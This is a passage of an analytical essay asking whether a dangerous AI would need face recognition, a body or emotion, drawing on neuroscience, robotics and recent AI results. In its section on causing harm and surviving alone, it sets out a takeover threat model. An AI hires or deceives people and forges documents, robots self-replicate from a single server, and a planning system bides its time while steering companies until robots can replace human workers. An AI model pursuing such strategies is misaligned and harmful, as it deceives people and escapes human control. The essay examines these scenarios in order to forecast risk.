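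The main alternative is that a single learning method produces all the specialised areas. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) defends a strong version, in which everything important the mind does is learned. On this view, people are born with only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout of the brain and a few simple circuits. Cannell points to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has much the same structure throughout. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes use "visual" cortex to do it.

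Cannell also cites the success of artificial neural networks that learn by simple, general methods. That argument has become stronger since 2015, because developers now use much the same kind of network for text, images and sound. Their success shows that general learning can produce many of these abilities, but the brain might still produce them another way.

He concedes that the specialised areas are in almost the same places in everybody, which seems to favour modules. If people learn to recognise faces from experience, it is not obvious why they should all use the same patch of brain.

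### Raising monkeys without faces

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested whether these areas depend on experience. They raised three macaques without letting them see a face. Caretakers wore welders' masks, played with the macaques several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered substitute mothers. The macaques could hear other monkeys, but a curtain kept them from seeing any. The researchers then scanned the macaques' brains while the animals looked at pictures, and compared the scans with those of monkeys raised normally.

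By the age of 200 days, the normally raised monkeys had four or five patches of cortex that responded more to faces than to objects. In the other three monkeys, this response was weak, inconsistent or absent. The rest of these three monkeys' visual system had developed normally, with patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand patches were, if anything, larger than those of the normally raised monkeys.

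Arcaro and colleagues suggest why the face patches form where they do. A newborn monkey's visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, with one part for the centre of gaze and others for the periphery. Young monkeys look straight at faces, so faces mostly stimulate the part for the centre of gaze. If this explanation is right, the patches can form in the same place in every monkey without an inborn template for faces.

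Other evidence complicates this. *Face processing in animal models* (2024) describes monkeys that preferred to look at faces even though they had seen none for their first few months, which suggests a rough inborn preference, but the monkeys raised without faces in Arcaro's experiment showed no such preference. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that in people blind from birth, the fusiform region responds selectively to 3D-printed faces that they explore by hand. The direction of their gaze can't explain this response, because they have never looked at anything. But they have presumably touched faces, so the result doesn't show that a face area can form without any experience of faces.

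According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024), a later review from the same laboratory, the monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys had begun to see faces. A brain may be able to develop these areas properly only during a limited period. A machine need not have this limit, because its developers can usually train it further at any time.

### Networks that divide the work

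Neural networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers know what was built in. *A tale of two lexica* describes how Katharina Dobs and her colleagues (2022) trained two networks of the same design, one to recognise faces and the other to recognise objects. Each network did worse at the other's task than the network trained for it, so what is useful for recognising faces is not ideal for recognising objects. The researchers also trained a single network on both tasks, and it separated into one system for faces and another for objects, although nobody had designed it to.

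The separation can develop without training on named categories. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) examined a network that had learned to tell images apart without any labels. Some of its units came to respond mainly to faces, and others to different categories. Silencing a group of units made the network worse at recognising the things that had activated them most.

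So a single learning method can produce parts that damage can remove one at a time. Cases like C.K.'s are evidence that the adult brain has separable parts, but they don't establish whether evolution or learning separated them.

In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran an artificial version of the monkey experiment. They removed every image containing a face from the training set of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Trained without those images, AlexNet showed no significant loss in telling faces from other things or from one another. It still developed units that responded mainly to faces, though they were less specialised than usual. The apparent conflict with the monkey result may not be real, because Arcaro and colleagues measured brain activity rather than skill at telling faces apart, and AlexNet is at best a rough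 model of monkey vision. A system with good general vision may therefore recognise faces even if its developers don't train it to.

### What leaving out a function would save

The dispute matters because it affects how much easier a system is to build without a given function. If functions are separate modules, the system needs less machinery, and developers don't have to work out how to build the missing module. If one method learns them all, omitting a function reduces the training and capacity needed, but developers must still find the method, and once they have it the missing function may be easy to add.

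Suppose, for illustration, that a mind has twenty functions and that building all of them takes twenty years. If each function is a separate module that takes a year to build, leaving out five saves five years. But if the learning method takes fifteen years to find and each function then takes three months to train, leaving out five saves only fifteen months.

I think the evidence favours the view that face recognition, at least, is learned from a rough inborn starting point. Forecasters should therefore be wary of assuming that a system without face recognition will arrive much sooner than one with it.

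On both views, a finished system may have parts used mostly for faces, and a smaller system could save computing power by doing without them. But in the monkeys raised without faces, the regions where face areas would have been responded to hands and objects, and even somewhat to faces. Leaving one function out of a brain of fixed size may only free some capacity for others, so a developer who wants to save computing power has to build a smaller network.

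### Seeing badly, or not at all

Recognising faces is a small part of vision, and some people live without any vision at all. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted people know about how animals look. They asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

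Colour is the easiest of these features for sighted people to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they mainly remembered what others had told them. The researchers concluded that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from other things they know about it, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. So in Turing's imitation game, the blind man could answer many questions about what things look like. A machine without sight might do so in a similar way, since people have written a great deal about animals.

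Current AI models can see, but less reliably than they reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent).

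The 73 per cent includes mistakes by small, cheap models as well as leading ones. An AI model assigned the causes of the mistakes, though a second model's total was close. The test has more questions with pictures than without, and the researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. None of the test's categories covers face recognition.

Models and people find different things hard, which is a better sign of how differently they are built. On the full set of questions, people did best on vision (84 per cent) and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76 per cent). The researchers later removed the questions that people often got wrong. On the remaining questions, the models did best on mathematics and procedures (98 per cent) and worst on vision (83 per cent).

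More thinking doesn't help much with vision either. Kelly and colleagues counted how often a model got all four versions of a question right on each of four tries. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematics and procedures but only 3 on vision. A model that misreads a picture usually can't correct the mistake by reasoning about it.

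A system can therefore be very good at mathematics and still see worse than most people. But every model in the test can process images to some extent, so we can't infer from the results how well a model with no vision would perform.

### What a face-blind system could not do

A system that couldn't tell faces apart would have trouble identifying people when it had only a picture to go on. It could not pick one person out of hours of camera footage, or notice that the official who inspected a site last week is now having lunch with a rival. If an opponent sent an impostor to a video call, the system would have to detect the deception from the impostor's voice or words.

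In most dealings through a computer, though, people identify one another by names, accounts, passwords and phone numbers. A system could negotiate a contract or break into a server without seeing anyone's face. Even in politics, which depends on meeting people, face blindness does not rule out success. John Hickenlooper, a US senator and former governor of Colorado, has said publicly that he has it. A politician can also have an aide whisper the names of guests, and a machine could hire someone to do the same.

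The AI could also use separate face-recognition software, which typically turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to others. Such software can check whether two pictures show the same person, or search a collection for the nearest match. It can run on a phone, so it would add little to the computing power that a large AI system needs.

Searching a large collection of faces is harder than comparing two pictures. If a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search through ten million strangers will produce about ten false matches. The program would then need other evidence, such as where each of the ten people was on the day the picture was taken.

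A match also provides only a name, and only if somebody has already labelled a photograph with it. The system would still have to know who the person is and what they want. It would need access to a suitable collection of photographs too, which a police force may have but a newly built AI system may not.

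## Fine motor control and having a body

A system that can't recognise faces can hire someone who can. Hands look harder to do without, because changing anything in the physical world, whether by wiring a data centre or by arresting a president, eventually requires somebody or something to move. Fine motor control, the ability to make small and precise movements such as threading a needle, is only part of the dispute. People who say that a dangerous AI would need a body may mean any of these:

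- **Thinking requires a body.** A mind can't reason unless it has a body to sense with and move. This is a claim about performance, and Stephen Hawking's career counts against it.
- **Concepts come only through a body.** A mind might manage without a body today, but only if it once learned its concepts by moving about and handling things. This is a claim about development, and Hawking's case can't test it.
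- **Power requires hands.** A mind without a body might think perfectly well and still be unable to do much about its conclusions.

### Brooks and the argument from evolution

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known case within AI that intelligence needs a body. Most AI researchers of the time gave their programs a ready-made description of the world, such as a list of boxes and bananas and which was above which, and had the program reason about the list. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, thought this left out the hard part. His argument runs roughly as follows:

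1. What a creature needs to know about a thing depends on what it is doing. A list of positions helps a monkey to reach the bananas, but not to tell whether they are rotten.
2. So no fixed set of symbols that somebody else has prepared will serve for every task.
3. The world itself is always complete and up to date, so a machine that senses it often enough, and in the right way, has little need of such descriptions.
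4. An intelligent machine must therefore get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action.

Brooks added that "typed input and output are no longer of interest", which disposes of Turing's imitation game and of every chatbot since.

Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, so humans have existed for less than a thousandth of the history of life. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving about and sensing the surroundings is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reason are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

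Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had described something similar in *Mind Children* (1988). Programmers found it comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. Moravec attributed it to how long each skill had been evolving. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas he called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old".

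Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* adds a condition to the explanation. To be hard to automate, a skill must be old and must also have been worth improving. Basic communication is old, but being good at it helps an animal little if its companions are bad at it, so evolution did little to perfect it. General reasoning is too recent for evolution to have perfected it. Perception and movement are both old and valuable, which would explain why they are so hard to match.

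Not everyone accepts that Moravec's paradox needs explaining. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has ever checked it against evidence. It is easy to collect examples that fit the paradox and forget the ones that don't, such as adding two small numbers, which is easy for both people and computers.

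Even if the paradox is true, the difficulty of movement doesn't show that a dangerous AI needs it. If movement is hard and reasoning is easy, a developer who leaves out movement avoids most of the work, and a machine that can prove theorems but can't tie a shoelace should arrive early. Brooks avoids this conclusion because he thought reasoning was easy only once a creature could move and sense.

We can't judge from the evolutionary timeline whether Brooks was right. Evolution had to add reasoning to animals that could already feed themselves, but developers can supply a machine with electricity, so it doesn't need to survive on its own before it can reason. Brooks considered the possibility that AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols, and replied that robots built on symbols performed worse than his own. That is good evidence about how to build robots, which need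 bodies by definition, but not about whether other AI systems need them.

Oren Etzioni made much the same point in *Intelligence without Robots*, his reply to Brooks. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but proposed operating systems and databases as the environments. A program that searches a database and acts on what it finds can sense and change its environment, and researchers don't have to maintain a robot.

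### Dreyfus, Lakoff and Núñez

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human know-how consists mostly of skills that nobody can write down as rules, and that having a body with needs makes some facts matter and others not. People understand a chair as something to sit on because they get tired and their knees bend the right way. He argued that a machine without a body would need somebody to state all this as facts. It would then need rules to select the relevant facts, and further rules for applying those rules, without end.

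This was a strong argument against the AI of 1972, which ran on explicit facts and rules. It is weaker against neural networks, which learn a great deal from examples without anyone having to state it. Dreyfus recognised the difference, but in the book's 1992 edition he still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs and a humanlike body.

Dreyfus's critics cited a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy, and had never used her hands until she was sixty. Other people had read to her all her life, and Sacks found her highly intelligent and very well read. Her case fills the gap in the "Helen-Hawking" argument because she had lacked both sight and the use of her hands from the start. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, with an inside and an outside, which felt things and which others could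 move around. He was right, but this means that intelligence needs only a very modest body, without fine motor control.

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued that even mathematics, which seems to be the kind of thinking least tied to the body, depends on bodily experience. Babies seem to have a small amount of arithmetic, such as telling two objects from three. Lakoff and Núñez argued that people extend it through metaphors drawn from four kinds of physical experience: collecting objects, building things out of parts, laying measuring sticks end to end, and walking along a path. Adding is like putting two piles together, and zero is like the place where a walk begins. Further metaphors connect one branch of mathematics to another, as when people treat numbers as points on a line. Lakoff and Núñez traced even the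 idea of infinity to imagining that a process that never stops, such as counting, has a final result.

The account is plausible for many ideas, but it is hard to test because anyone who looks long enough can find a metaphor for any idea. It also covers only human mathematics. People may learn addition from piles of pebbles because they have pebbles at hand, and a system with other materials might learn it another way.

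### Kittens in a carousel

The best experimental evidence that movement matters for development comes from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, when they placed them in pairs in a small carousel where they could see. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other round in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten caused what it saw to change.

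Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible under one half and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

In a later experiment, in 1970, Hein and his colleagues let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. When tested, the kittens could guide their movements by sight with the first eye but not with the second. Because the same kittens succeeded with one eye and failed with the other, it was harder to blame the failure on a general effect of being carried, such as timidity.

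Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues suspected that the passengers had been bored. They tested kittens that could not walk around, letting some watch toy cars race and others operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens with as much light but less to interest them did not. Boredom could also explain the one-eyed result, if the kittens paid less attention whenever they were riding.

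If Walk was right, the kittens needed a reason to look, which walking normally supplies. Even if Held and Hein's own explanation is correct, the experiment shows less than people sometimes conclude from it. The passenger kittens had bodies and could move about in the dark between sessions. They failed to learn to guide their paws by sight, a skill that one would expect a body to help with. Nobody tested whether they were worse at remembering or solving problems.

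### People born without arms

When you watch somebody play the guitar, parts of your brain that control your own hands become active. Some neuroscientists concluded that you understand what the guitarist is doing by silently imitating it, which they call *motor simulation*. If this version of the embodied theory is right, people born without arms should be bad at recognising what other people do with theirs, which researchers can test.

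Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with missing or severely shortened arms. The participants watched videos of an actress miming actions such as cutting with scissors, seeing a third of a second of each at first and then gradually more. All five recognised the actions as well as people with ordinary arms did.

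A harder test gave a less clear result. The researchers reduced an actor to a dozen moving dots at his main joints and asked participants what he was doing. Three of the five did worse on arm actions, relative to leg actions, than the comparison group, and two did slightly better. In 2016 the researchers took those two as proof that sight alone was enough even for this test.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed their minds. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three more people and compared all eight with 27 others.

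| Test | Born without typical arms | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of video needed to recognise a mimed action (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Arm actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Leg actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions in ordinary video, out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The leg figures exclude one participant who also had no legs and did badly on both kinds of dots. So people seem to recognise ordinary actions by sight, and being able to imitate an action seems to help when the picture is poor.

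This evidence is limited because several of the eight had fingers or hands on very short arms, and the comparison of medians rests on few people. The eight may also have become unusually good at perceiving actions by sight, although Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this unlikely because other studies found that such people use much the same brain areas as everyone else. Still, they performed as they did without ever having had typical arms. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* similarly reports that some people whose faces have been paralysed since birth recognise other people's expressions as well as anyone.

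### Life without a cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains more than half of the brain's neurons and makes movements smooth and accurate. A few people are born without one. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a woman of 24 who came to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans found no cerebellar tissue. She had first stood without help at four, spoken intelligibly at six and walked at seven, and she had never run or jumped. She was married with a daughter, and the doctors judged her mental impairment to be mild.

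She was unusual even among people without a cerebellum, so her case is weaker evidence than it looks that a mind can develop with very poor control of the body. Most known cases are infants or children with severe mental impairment and other serious damage to the nervous system, according to a passage by Yu and colleagues quoted in ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing*.

Jeremy Schmahmann, a neurologist at Harvard, would also object to treating the cerebellum as an organ of movement. Its circuitry is nearly the same throughout, and different parts of it connect to different areas of the cortex, including areas for planning and language. He infers that it does the same thing for thought as it does for walking. "It doesn't make things. It makes things better," he says in NPR's *A Man's Incomplete Brain Reveals Cerebellum's Role In Thought And Emotion* (2015). In 1998 he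 and Janet Sherman described 20 patients with cerebellar damage who had trouble with planning, mental arithmetic and grammar. Some of them also made inappropriate jokes.

The man in that title is Jonathan Keleher, who was born without a cerebellum. At 33 he lived on his own and held an office job. He learned to speak clearly and show emotion through years of deliberate teaching. Soon after getting his driving licence, he wrecked his father's car at a busy junction, where he could not keep track of everything at once. His sister says he is a great listener but not introspective, and he agrees.

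In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) call it a "neuromyth" that people without a cerebellum can be unimpaired. They write that every well-studied case had both motor and cognitive problems. A later study of probably the same woman, *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2018), found that she still could not learn to blink in response to a signal after a week of intensive training, and that she misjudged short intervals of time.

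It is less clear how much cerebellar damage impairs thinking. *The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective/Schmahmann Syndrome* (Argyropoulos, van Dun and colleagues, 2019), a review by specialists including Schmahmann, calls the evidence on cognition "somewhat contentious". Patients usually score in the normal range on tests of perception and memory. Any difficulties they have tend to involve planning and self-control, and to be milder than those that follow damage to the front of the brain.

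Schmahmann's reply means these cases can't be used so simply, but it doesn't support the embodied theory. If one circuit refines both movements and thoughts, losing it will harm both, even if the thoughts never depended on the movements. Davies's dedication question applies here too, because the cerebellum serves more than movement. That is a problem for anyone who wants to subtract the cerebellum from an estimate of the brain's computing power, but not for anyone who only wants to know whether a motionless machine could plan.

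### Mathematics without a body

Developers have trained many language models without giving them bodies, which nobody could do with a child. These models learned grammar, and enough about chairs to discuss them sensibly, from text written by people with bodies. Their abilities contradict the fourth step of Brooks's argument, since typed input and output turned out to be enough for a great deal.

Mathematics is a stricter test than conversation, because a model can't pass it by sounding fluent. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). The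 problem is about points and distances, where Lakoff and Núñez would expect experience with measuring sticks to matter.

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and a computer checked the main result. Humans have no bodily experience of four-dimensional spheres either, so having a body can have given mathematicians only indirect help with the problem.

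These results refute the claims that abstract thinking requires a body and that a mind can acquire mathematical concepts only through a body of its own. They do not refute Lakoff and Núñez's account of how *people* acquire those concepts, or show whether a machine could have learned mathematics if no creature with a body had written any down.

Whether the models understand the problems they solve matters little for forecasting danger. A defender of embodiment can still say that they don't, but a plan to steal money succeeds or fails in the same way whether or not its author understands money in Dreyfus's sense.

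The kittens' lesson may also partly apply to AI. Developers train many current models partly by letting them act and giving them feedback on the results, for example by running a program the model has written and rewarding the model if the program works. As with the walking kitten, what the model does affects what it receives next. Advanced abilities may require this kind of feedback, but a computer can provide it to a model that has no body.

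### What robots can do

Robots' physical skills have improved more slowly than AI's mathematical ability. Speakers at a December 2025 conference warned that many robots that could dance or do a backflip still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water, according to Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025). A backflip can be the same every time, but a glass may be wet, half full or behind a jug. According to the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of "Robot Olympics" events for this reason, including spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and putting a key in a lock.

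*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. A production line makes this work easier for a robot because the parts are familiar and people have arranged everything around the task.

A robot that rarely fails at any one step can still fail often at a long job. Suppose repairing a pump takes twenty steps, and a robot succeeds at each step 96 per cent of the time but can't recover from a mistake. It will repair the pump about 44 per cent of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again would do much better, so the ability to recover may matter more than the success rate at each step.

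General-purpose language models can now control a body too, though not very well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A real robot could well do worse, because its parts wear out and its fingers get greasy. But the result suggests that a system may pick up some control of a body from general training, even if its developers had no interest in robots.

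### Causing harm and surviving alone

An AI wouldn't need hands to cause some kinds of harm. Software can move money, shut down equipment or publish a forged document, and people will do physical work for an employer they have never met. In 1947, Turing described human servants who would take the place of a computer's limbs, and they would need only instructions. The head of a mining company and a general similarly rely on other people to dig and fight.

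People who work for an AI system want payment, may ask questions, and may go to the police. The system has to be persuasive or deceptive enough to make up for its lack of hands, so leaving out one function makes others more important. It also needs those people to stay alive and the economy to keep running.

To operate without people, an AI would need far more than a pair of robot hands. It would have to mine metals, keep power stations running, make replacement chips and repair the machines that do all this. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes how such a system might start with one AI server, one solar cell and one robot that the AI operates remotely, in an otherwise empty world. The robot builds a crude second robot out of salvaged car parts, those two build two more, and the four build another four. Ten rounds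 of this would produce about a thousand robots, and twenty about a million.

Byrnes then notes that every robot needs a mind to operate it, a condition he had missed in an earlier version of the story. If one high-end graphics chip can run a human-level AI at human speed, a thousand robots need a thousand chips. If each AI takes 10,000 chips, they need ten million, and the story "basically falls apart". He cites sales of about 130,000 for one powerful gaming chip by January 2023. Those chips could operate 130,000 robots on the first assumption and 13 on the second. He thinks one chip will probably be enough after some years of software improvements.

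Each robot could need fewer chips than each mind. A robot carrying scrap metal doesn't need a mind as capable as a brilliant scientist's to direct every step, and one capable system could plan for many simple machines. Brooks built two toy cars that avoided obstacles, wandered about and chased moving things, each with a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Building a robot from a wrecked car is much harder than chasing things, and no robot today comes close to doing it.

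Salvage would also run out, and chips fail. Byrnes deliberately leaves aside how a few robots could improvise a semiconductor industry, which now depends on specialised machines and materials from many countries. He therefore explains how a few robots might become many, but not how they would keep their minds running for decades.

A system that plans ahead could avoid most of these difficulties by waiting. Companies are already building robots for their own reasons, and a system with influence over those companies could encourage the work and depend on human labour until robots could replace it. Its need for people would protect them only for a time. That need would offer even less protection against a system that plans badly, or that has no goal of staying on when the power fails, because such a system could start a catastrophe that it couldn't survive.

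## Emotion and motivation

A machine without hands could hire people to do physical work, but it would first need a goal. In humans, motivation goes together with emotion. People fear losing things, hope to gain them and get angry with whoever stands in the way. They often imagine machines as having none of these emotions. If reasoning or planning depends on emotion, such a machine may never reason or plan well enough to do much harm.

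"Emotion" covers several functions, and showing that a machine needs one of them does not show that it needs the others. For example, an accountant discovers that tomorrow's payroll file has vanished. Her stomach drops, and the unpleasantness of that moment is *felt experience*. She abandons the report she was writing, which takes a *control system* that sets priorities and interrupts current work. She cares about the file because she wants her colleagues to be paid and wants to keep her job, and these wants are her *source of goals*. She can also tell from a colleague's voice that he is frightened, which takes *knowledge of other people's emotions*.

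### The patient who knew but did not feel

The best-known argument that reason needs emotion comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he describes a patient he calls Elliot. Elliot had a good job and a family until surgeons removed a brain tumour and the frontal lobe tissue it had damaged. The worst damage was in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, which is low behind the forehead, near the midline. Afterwards Elliot could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt.

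Low intelligence did not explain this, since Elliot's IQ was in the superior range. He passed a card-sorting test that most patients with frontal damage fail, and he made sensible estimates of things like the number of giraffes in New York City. He also knew how people ought to behave. In a test about what might happen after a bank teller hands over too much money, he considered the consequences more often than the comparison group did.

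But Elliot told the story of his ruin so calmly that Damasio felt he was suffering more than Elliot was. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that such things had once moved him but no longer did. Damasio summed up Elliot's condition as "to know but not to feel".

Discover magazine retells another of Damasio's stories, in which he asked a patient to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The patient spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each date. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

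Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means bodily), set out in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996). When something goes badly, the brain stores a link between that kind of situation and the state of the body at the time, such as a racing heart. When a similar situation comes up, the link revives that bodily state, which marks an option as bad before the person has thought it through. The person can then discard most options quickly and reason about the few that remain. Without markers, the options look much alike, and the person has to work through them by logic, which is slow and often goes wrong.

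A machine would need less to meet the requirements of the somatic marker hypothesis than people sometimes suppose. Damasio thinks the brain often skips the body and produces the pattern that a racing heart would have caused, which he calls the "as if" loop. He also thinks markers can work unconsciously. So even on his account, good decisions do not always require a bodily reaction or a conscious feeling, but they do require a quick, learned estimate of how good or bad each option is.

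### Four decks of cards

Elliot passed so many tests that Damasio's group at the University of Iowa needed a new one to detect his problem. In the *Iowa Gambling Task*, players start with a $2,000 loan of play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. They don't know how many cards they will turn over or what the decks contain.

| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
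|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Several, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player who drew every card from decks A and B would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while one who drew only from C and D would gain $2,500.

In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave the task to 44 healthy people, six patients with damage like Elliot's and nine with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy people and the patients with damage elsewhere tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while and then moved to C and D. The patients with damage like Elliot's kept going back to A and B. The researchers retested one of them three times over several months and saw no improvement.

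A follow-up, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), made the task famous. The researchers measured how much players sweated, a sign of emotional arousal, and paused the game from time to time to ask what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat more ahead of risky choices, and to choose well, before they could say which decks were risky. The patients never developed this sweating response and kept choosing badly, even those who worked out which decks to avoid. The researchers concluded that unconscious emotional signals guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without these signals may not be enough to produce good choices.

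### What players really know

The 1997 result depends on how well the questions brought out what players knew. The researchers had asked them to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave things out when they answer such open questions. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with 20 students and asked much more specific questions. After the first 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, players rated each deck and estimated its usual gain, how many cards in ten brought a loss, and the average loss. From these answers the researchers could work out what each player ought to expect from a deck:

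expected result per card = gain − (losing cards in ten ÷ 10) × average loss

For deck B the right answer is 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250 = −$25.

At every stage, most players knew that one of the better decks was best, and they showed this more reliably in their answers than in their choices. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Their conscious knowledge was therefore enough to explain their success, although Maia and McClelland accept that they did not rule out an unconscious signal.

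They also question the evidence from sweating. In the original game, the bad decks are also more variable, so players may sweat because they are uncertain. When other researchers made the good decks more variable, players sweated more before choosing from those decks.

Another possible explanation for the patients' failure is that they have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. Decks A and B look best at the start, and deck B pays out nine times before its first loss of $1,250. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

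Bechara, Damasio and colleagues pointed out in their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), that Maia and McClelland's 2004 experiment included no patients and didn't measure sweating. This limits what the experiment shows about bodily signals, but it doesn't restore the claim that players choose well before they know why.

It remains true that Elliot and patients like him can often say what the right choice is and then fail to make it, both in the laboratory and at home. Whether or not what they lack should be called "emotion", a mind needs something that makes it act on its estimate of what is best.

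A computer program can have such a link without anything resembling Elliot's lost feelings. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), notes that a rising human chess player who suddenly lost all passion for the game would be crippled, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without ever having any. It scored positions and chose moves that led to high scores. Today's best chess programs also contain a neural network that evaluates a position without searching ahead, and they play worse without it. The network does much the same job as a somatic marker because it reduces how much the program has to work out.

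Assigning value is easy in chess because the rules define winning. Elliot had no such rules for judging the value of a business partner. A machine that runs a company would also need to estimate the value of many things without such rules, and chess programs do not show that it could.

### Growing up without normal emotion

Elliot had more than thirty years of ordinary emotions before his operation, so his case is evidence about whether people need emotion to use abilities they have already learned, and only weak evidence about whether they need it to learn them. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (1999), studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. Both had normal intelligence, but they lied and stole and showed no guilt. Unlike Elliot, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning.

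The comparison involves only two cases, so it can at most suggest that people need some of this emotional machinery to learn right from wrong, but not to learn language or arithmetic. The two people would be poor models for a machine that patiently accumulates power, because neither made realistic plans for the future, and the man's thefts were petty and badly planned.

A woman known as S.M. has a narrower deficit, a lack of fear. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdalae, two structures deep in the brain that help to produce fear. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and his colleagues reported taking her to a pet shop, where she held a snake for several minutes and kept asking to touch the more dangerous ones, although she had always said that she hated snakes. In a haunted house she startled one of the actors by poking him in the head. A man had once held a knife to her throat in a park at night,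 and she walked through the same park the next day.

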